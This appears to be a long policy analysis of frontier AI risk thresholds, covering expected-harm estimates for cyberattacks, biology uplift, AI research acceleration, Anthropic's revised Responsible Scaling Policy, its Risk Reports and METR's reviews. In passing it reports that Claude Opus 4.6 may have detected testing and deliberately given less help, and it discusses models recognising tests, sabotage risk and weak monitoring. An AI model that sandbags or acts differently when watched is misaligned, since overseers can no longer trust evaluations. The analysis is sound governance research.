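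Stelling and colleagues add that a developer without a stated limit still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. If a company decides that filters and account bans are enough for a model that can help novices with pathogens, it has accepted whatever risk remains. Outsiders cannot see how large the company thinks that risk is, or tell when it starts accepting more.

Meta's 2025 framework, which used outcome-based thresholds, came closer than most to starting from a limit on risk. It began with catastrophic outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with limited skill, and described the threat scenarios that could lead to them. The thresholds depended on how far a model would help someone carry out a scenario. If the model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, Meta would classify it as Critical and stop development. If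 it would help significantly but not enough to complete a scenario, Meta would classify it as High and not release it.

Meta's framework used part of this idea. It started from the harm and worked back to the capability, and the word "uniquely" excluded help that people could get elsewhere. But it set no limit on how probable the outcome could be, so it could not show that a model just below High was safe enough. Meta was still on Zhu's list of published frameworks in September 2026, but that does not show that the 2025 thresholds still apply.

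### A common measure of harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt to connect company thresholds to expected harm. They wanted a common minimum that outsiders could audit, with each company free to be stricter. Their measure applies the expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm from each success) to every route of attack and adds up the differences that the model makes:

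ΔE[H] = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where the subscript 1 marks values with the model and 0 marks values without it. AI can increase the total through more attempts, better attempts or worse consequences. For cyberattacks, they assumed that AI changes the first two and held the harm from each success fixed.

Their baseline is about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, based on victim surveys in Britain and the United States and on cybersecurity spending. In 2024, the FBI received about 860,000 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses. The $500 billion estimate is about thirty times as large because it covers the whole world, unreported crime and the cost of defence. A developer that used the FBI's figure to set its threshold would greatly understate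 the harm.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten routes, from phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks by states on national infrastructure. They chose the values for each route to make the total come to $500 billion, so the division is an assumption rather than a finding. They then estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add under different release conditions.

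| Release condition | Added harm a year, central baseline | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| API for vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
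| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

They broke the release multiplier down into parts, with separate values for each type of attacker:

s = A × C × T × D + L

Here A is the attacker's access, C the share of the model's capability that remains available, T the rate at which the attacker can use it, D the chance of escaping detection, and L leakage by other means, such as theft. For vetted access, the multiplier is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Nobody has measured these values. To rely on the result for vetted access, a company would need an audit of how often impostors pass its checks and how often users get around its safeguards.

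Anterola and colleagues used $1 billion of added harm a year as a reference point. The figure comes from state-law definitions of catastrophic risk, although those concern damage from a single incident. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives the exposure a developer could allow, which is about 1.5 per cent of the exposure public access would create.

Most of the added harm, $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, comes from ordinary crime: phishing, fraudulent business emails, common malware and ransomware against small firms. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from ordinary crime, the total would still be about $30.7 billion.

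The same breakdown shows a weakness in using the harm limit to place a threshold. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if the model could not complete sophisticated attacks on large companies but helped just as much with ordinary crime, it would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm through a public API, fifty times the reference point. A developer applying the limit would therefore have had to restrict models before they gained the advanced skills that company thresholds describe.

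Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger on separate evidence, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. No model completed the whole attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. They would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, measured with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The budget must be fixed because models succeed more often with more computation. Higher triggers would cover the discovery of unknown software flaws and full attacks on well-defended targets.

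If both companies had used this trigger, both would have had to respond in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, although the model had done better on the test than GPT-5.5.

The statistical rule for the trigger offers less protection against chance than Anterola and colleagues intended. To keep one lucky attempt from setting off the trigger, they would act only when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an uncertain success rate, is above zero. But it is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 per cent. The rule is therefore the same as acting on the first success, which may be a sensible precaution but does not filter out luck.

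### One route of attack, worked through

Take ransomware against large companies. In the baseline, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to the model adds 10 per cent more attempts and that 60 per cent of the extra ones succeed:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

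They take the 60 per cent from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network. They also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, from getting in to collecting the money. This gives 8.4 per cent, about a seventh as much, and they do not resolve the difference. If 8.4 per cent is right, the added harm falls to $1.68 billion.

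The following table shows how such changes affect the exposure a developer could allow if the $1 billion limit applied to this route alone. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Added harm through a public API | Allowed share of public exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | $12 billion | 8% |
| Success rate of 8.4% instead of 60% | $1.68 billion | 60% |
| Total cybercrime baseline of $100 billion | $2.4 billion | 42% |
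| Total cybercrime baseline of $1 trillion | $24 billion | 4% |
| Existing attackers also reach 60% success | $32 billion | 3% |

The last row matters because the central calculation counts only extra attempts and assumes existing attackers don't use the model. If they did, 55,000 attempts would produce 33,000 successes, 8,000 more than before.

These differences would change a company's decision. Anterola and colleagues assume that ordinary safety filters reduce exposure on this route to 55 per cent of public access. With the lower success rate, a filtered API would add $0.92 billion and pass, but with the higher rate it would add $6.6 billion and fail by a wide margin.

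Turning the formula round gives a capability threshold, which is what Koessler and colleagues want a risk limit to produce. The highest acceptable success rate is the limit divided by the multiplier, the extra attempts and the harm from each success. For a public API, that is

$1 billion ÷ (1 × 5,000 × $4 million) = 5 per cent

GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 20 per cent of attempts, would be well over the threshold. But if total cybercrime damage is $100 billion rather than $500 billion, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and GPT-5.5 is under it. If the total is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. For vetted users, whose multiplier on this route is 0.009, no success rate would reach the limit, because even 5,000 successful attacks would count for only $180 million. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how the company plans to release the model,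 and this conclusion is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons. They divided an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to complete all six, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, but they did not calculate that product.

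The more likely a novice already is to complete a stage, the less help at that stage can raise the overall chance of success. In an invented example, a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing the planning stage and a 1 per cent chance of preparing the agent correctly. A model that made planning certain would double the overall chance of success, while one that raised the chance at the preparation stage to 5 per cent would multiply it by five. Current tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score close to the maximum, and provide much less evidence about the stages that depend on equipment and practical skill.

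Some stages also have more than one route. If an attacker could acquire materials in two independent ways, with chances of success of 10 and 20 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. A model of the attack that included only one route would understate the danger. Laboratory automation and AI tools for designing biological molecules may lower practical barriers, so an estimate could soon be out of date.

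Cyber researchers can correct their estimates against thousands of real incidents. In a given year, almost no one attempts a sophisticated biological attack, nobody has observed a modern one succeed from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical. Specialists can make structured guesses about each stage of an attack, but they have no record to check those guesses against.

Uplift trials are the closest thing to a full test. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning. Opus 4.6 then appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences may be noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic published no uncertainty ranges for them. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than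 it could.

Anterola and colleagues could only describe what a threshold would require. Specialists would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the ranges into an overall increase in the chance of success. The threshold might be a doubling of that chance, provided that most of the increase came from acquiring, preparing and delivering the agent. No published study yet provides estimates for these practical stages.

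### A test of speed for automated AI research

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues stopped using expected harm as the measure because the harm has no precedent and could come about in more than one way. They proposed measuring how fast AI is improving instead. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend over at least three months.

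They derived this from existing company thresholds. Anthropic's threshold refers to AI progress at double the usual rate, which yields twelve extra months over a year. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Three months at that speed yields fifteen months of progress, also twelve more than usual. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit either.

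To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the company's recent rate is

r = (C_new − C_old) ÷ (t_new − t_old)

and the threshold is r ÷ r₀ ≥ 5, where r₀ is the rate in a fixed earlier period. If the earlier period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise the standard along with the result and might never trigger a response.

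Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the index rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been 16.4, so progress was now 2.7 times as fast, and the model did not cross the threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio was 3.3.

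This test is easier to audit than an estimate of harm, but it has gaps. A jump might come from more computing power rather than from AI doing the research, although Anterola and colleagues think that faster progress could justify extra safeguards whatever its cause. A company could lower its measured rate by delaying a release. The test also measures past progress, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model was available to help. Finally, the test doesn't state how much harm would follow from a fivefold acceleration, so Campos's complaint about capability thresholds could also apply to it.

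### False precision and hidden judgements

The $67.9 billion total looks more precise than its inputs justify. Anterola and colleagues did not carry the uncertainty in their inputs through to the result, and they are confident in only one cyber conclusion, that public access would exceed the $1 billion reference across the whole range of baselines. That conclusion also depends on how many extra attacks the model causes. For phishing, they assume a 20 per cent increase. If every such increase were about seventy times smaller, so that phishing rose by 0.3 per cent, the total would fall below the reference. That seems a large error, but no measurement rules it out.

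A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty. Expected harm is the product of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success, so halving all three estimates cuts it to an eighth, and each change may look defensible on its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each factor, or having regulators check the figures. Regulators would often need to make their own estimates, using intelligence about attackers that companies do not have.

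Even perfect risk estimates would not settle how much harm is acceptable. People disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of a technology. Maritime regulators approached this question by using company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculating aviation's revenue per death, and applying that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

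Supporters of risk limits reply that a capability threshold also depends on judgements about how much risk is tolerable, but makes them less visible. When OpenAI requires safeguards for a model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats, it implies that the risk from slightly less help is tolerable. Whoever chose that threshold had some idea of how many novices might try and how bad the result could be. Karnofsky's tripwires also began with dollar figures for the damage.

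Writing the judgement as a number does not necessarily improve the decision, though the reply is right that nobody can avoid making the judgement. In cyber, the attempt was useful because it showed how strongly the result depends on who gets access and identified the measurements that would matter most, but it could not place a threshold to within a factor of ten. In biology, it produced a list of missing evidence. Given these results, a developer can use a risk limit to challenge a capability threshold, but would be unwise to dismiss a worrying test result because of the risk estimate.

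Supporters disagree about what should happen when the estimate is this poor. Koessler and colleagues would give the risk limit less weight and rely on capability thresholds. Campos puts the burden of proof on the developer. He argues that in risk management, an organisation that cannot show its risk is below the limit has failed. Under his rule, the lack of a defensible estimate of biological risk would count against releasing the model.

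## The case for judgement with published reasoning

Anthropic responded differently to poor evidence on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced most of its fixed levels with the company's judgement and a requirement to publish its reasoning. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Karnofsky, who had set out the conditions for a good tripwire in 2024, led the rewriting and defended it in a long blog post.

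In the new policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. A developer can base this argument on the limits of a model's abilities, on safeguards or on evidence about the model's behaviour, and can change the mix as the technology changes. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a strong argument may be very different from another's.

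### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic had been loosening its rules since 2024. Its first policy required new tests every three months. In a review of that policy's first year, summarised on its website, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic could count both as lapses because its rules were specific, although the delay mattered much less than the weak elicitation. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. From version 2.0 it no longer fixed its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them first.

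When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The company called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

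Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by applying its safeguards as a precaution. This dealt with its own models, but Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for restricting other companies' models. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

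The higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, posed another problem. RAND, a research organisation, grades the security of model weights, and its top grade, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined these levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

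Anthropic's account supports fixed levels more than its conclusion suggests. ASL-3 was the most demanding level it had defined in detail. The requirement led the company to build better classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and it put the safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The levels it doubted it could meet were the ones it had left largely undefined.

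### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

Suppose two models produce equally ambiguous test results. If the first has crossed its threshold, the company must switch on filters it has already built, but if the second has, the company must halt development until it can keep out state hackers. Staff will feel much more pressure to find the second model below its threshold, and this may mislead the public about the more serious danger.

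One of Anthropic's last decisions under the old policy shows how such pressure could arise. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. This does not show that anyone at Anthropic biased the decision. The company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

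The problem is real, but the argument does not establish that dropping the burdensome response is the best solution. Anthropic could have kept the response and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It says in version 3.0 that independent bodies should ideally judge such arguments for all developers, but it did not give one that power over its own models. Making a declaration less burdensome gives a developer less reason to avoid it, but the declaration also achieves less.

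### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Version 3.0 has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever other companies do. The second consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
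| Significant help for expert-backed teams in making weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Enough access and autonomy for a model to sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
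| Dramatic acceleration of research, for now measured only in AI | Carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and test its models' alignment systematically | A strong argument covering state attackers, the company's own insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Some of the recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. For example, the old policy would have required security against theft by states at its higher levels. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers and dropped its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the policy.

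Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security against the theft of model weights. The company also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures.

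The main new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model the public can use, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must describe how each danger could arise, the evidence on its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic adds little to the overall risk only because other companies' models are also dangerous, it must still say that the overall risk is high.

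Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold) and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to assess its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive a version with almost nothing removed.

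The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists non-binding public goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. By April 2026, it had launched the unconventional security projects it had planned and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Another goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal with an automated system in October 2026, three months early. The goal was substantive, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and judged the result.

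### How the policy changed by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in under five months. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which partly addresses the complaint that reviews happen only in narrow cases. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a model can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

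In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic again redefined its AI research threshold and promised to disclose every redaction in the public report. It also weakened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show that version to at least 200 employees, while the rest see one with minimal redactions. Version 3.0 also required comments from "separate internal reviewers", but the current text calls only for comprehensive internal feedback. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

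### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

Much of the criticism concerned the promise to pause. At the start of version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omits this language. Karnofsky acknowledged that the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in the new policy, but others replied that the commitments had been stronger than he suggested. Commenters on the forum LessWrong had already argued about this under Hubinger's post.

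In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Its second policy, from October 2024, had a much broader exception for competitors, so Anthropic had no unconditional promise left to break in 2026. But its summary of the October 2024 changes said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Readers had good reason to think the promise was firm, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

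They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

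The third option does not remove the temptation that worried Williams and Freund about the second. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the danger from others. It now has to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors in the Risk Report, and get the approval of the board and the trust, so a weak argument would be easier to detect. Williams and Freund also saw a drawback in losing the pause. A company that halts its own work signals, at its own expense, that the danger is serious. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending a release would not have the same effect.

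They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its Roadmap goals or getting board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

The dispute resumed in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings because it abandoned the company's commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility and listed sacrifices it had made for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that several of these were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make some of them. He considers the company's safety culture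 relatively strong but still inadequate.

A month later Anthropic did pause, though not in the way its old policy described. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent steps voluntary and still describes a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Supporters of judgement can fairly say that a company with no firm promise to pause held back its products anyway. But because Anthropic chose to pause, outsiders can't use its policy to judge when the pause should end.

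### What the first two Risk Reports found

Anthropic's first Risk Report, issued in February 2026, rated the risk from misalignment, which arises when a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, as very low in high-stakes settings. It also argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI-automated research was very low. METR examined this second claim with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support the claim. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. The approach worked much as its supporters hoped in this case, because outsiders found a weak argument and had a chance to get it changed.

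The second report, published on 14 August, has 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. It gives unusually detailed reasoning for this label, which on its own would be open to the objection that Campos made to "unlikely". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, some much weaker than others. The company thinks its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had pervasive, undetected misalignment. It therefore relies on a separate claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

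Anthropic disclosed in the report that it had not run its biological-weapon classifiers on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These classifiers are part of ASL-3, the fixed standard that Anthropic had presented as a success. A security blogger writes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above low. A precise commitment did not prevent the lapse, but the public could learn of it because Anthropic had a duty to report on its safeguards.

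In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses other disclosures, including a production run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He was sceptical of Risk Reports when Anthropic introduced them and now says he was wrong.

METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples removed from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker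 than the public evidence suggested.

This verdict is only partly reassuring. An argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic will then need the evidence about alignment that the reviewers found lacking. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but had little means of checking the facts. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

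METR had much more access for a second review, on automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR supported the company's view that the risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the AI research threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had written publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have known from it how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

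On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both can be true because the rule lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

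The declaration gives some support to the argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, reaching the highest research threshold would have required Anthropic to meet at least its ASL-4 security standard. Once a declaration no longer triggered that requirement, the company made one based on a forecast. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks, so the less demanding response may not be why Anthropic made the declaration.

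### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can still check dates and documents. Anthropic published its second Risk Report within six months of the first and logs changes to its policy and Roadmap. Readers can compare successive reports and see whether the company has weakened a goal and where it has removed text. They can also test its reasoning, as METR did on automated research.

Outsiders have largely lost the ability to point to a breach when Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model. If Anthropic had declared under version 2.2 that a model had crossed a threshold, and had then released it without the required safeguards, anyone could have said that it had broken its rule. Under the current policy, Anthropic can report a high risk, argue that the benefits justify it and release the model without breaking any rule, as long as it keeps its narrower commitments. This loss is smaller than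 it may seem, because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it had never fully defined ASL-4.

The November declaration also left unclear when an outside review becomes compulsory. A review is required for a report that covers a model over the AI research threshold, but Anthropic based its declaration on models it expects to build. It did not identify those models in the filing or say when they will arrive. Anthropic is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies and has promised further reports.

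In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside auditors can do much until companies make clearer claims. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, and companies rarely describe their risks in a standard form that someone could verify or disprove. She argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they rely on opaque judgement, so she wants companies to publish the evidence itself.

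Anthropic has begun to give some outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so they can see evidence that the company will not publish. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot fully check why it thinks the risk was low and must trust its judgement as well as Anthropic's.

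## The case for shared or legally required thresholds

Anthropic can report openly on its own models, but it has no control over other developers' models. In version 3.0 of its policy, it turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry because it did not think it could commit to them alone. Supporters of shared thresholds want every developer of comparable models to face the same limit, by agreement or by law, so that a careful company does not lose customers to careless competitors.

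### What a developer loses by waiting alone

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models that both need six more months of work on safeguards. Each company can release its model now or wait. Customers will spend $10 billion on AI during those six months. If the companies make the same choice, they split the money equally. If only one releases, it earns $9 billion and the other earns $1 billion from its older products. A catastrophe would hurt both companies, and each estimates its own expected loss at $2 billion if one model is released and $3 billion if both are.

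The table shows what each company expects to earn after subtracting that loss, in billions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 5, B 5 | A −1, B 7 |
| A releases | A 7, B −1 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by releasing, whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B waits, and 2 instead of −1 if B releases. B is in the same position, so both release and each gets 2, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

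If A waits alone, it gives up $3 billion, but the expected loss to each company falls only from $3 billion to $2 billion, because many attackers who can't use A's model will use B's.

An enforced rule can make waiting the better choice for A. If the penalty for early release is more than $2 billion, A does better by waiting as long as B waits too. If it is more than $3 billion, A does better by waiting even if B releases. If regulators catch only half of early releases, the penalties must be twice as large to have the same effect.

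Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety. In the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) write that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time. They list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to doing so together.

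### When waiting alone makes sense

The table assumes that the two models are equally good. If B is a year behind, A can wait six months and still release first, losing only the revenue from the delay. Leads of that size are rare. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model "very substantial" in such a race. A lead of a few months might cover that delay, but not the years it could take to build defences against state hackers.

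A company may also wait because it expects others to follow. Suppose B copies A's choice with probability p and otherwise releases. If A waits, it can expect

5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

If A releases, B releases too and A gets 2. Waiting is therefore better when p is above one half.

Amodei believes that companies copy each other's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best for the company in the lead, although he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His account is plausible, but he has a stake in it and gives no figures. A company also gives up much less by copying a practice that helps it recruit than by copying a pause.

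*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. This suggests that p is not zero. But Huamani and Chan link the consensus to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning, so the companies may have been responding to those events rather than to one another. A company also gives up very little by endorsing a slower pace.

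The collective-action argument is weakest for dangers that arise inside a company. If a model might sabotage its developer's systems, halting work on it removes that danger whatever competitors do. The argument also depends on how much the harms from different companies' models overlap. In the table, an attacker without A's model could get much of the same help from B's. If the harms added up instead, the expected loss with both models released would be $4 billion, and A could halve it by waiting, even if B did not.

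### Clauses that let a company relax

Several companies account for the collective-action problem in their frameworks by reserving the right to lower their safeguards if competitors do not match them. In 2023, Anthropic included a footnote with an exception for an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor (for example, a rogue state) scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor, and Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. A competitor that released a poorly protected model to win customers would not have met this description.

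Such a competitor could have fit the broader October 2024 version, which covered any developer that posed a serious risk because it lacked equivalent safeguards at a capability threshold. Anthropic no longer needed an imminent catastrophe or talks with governments before acting. It reasoned that if such a developer existed, its own actions would add only a little risk. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

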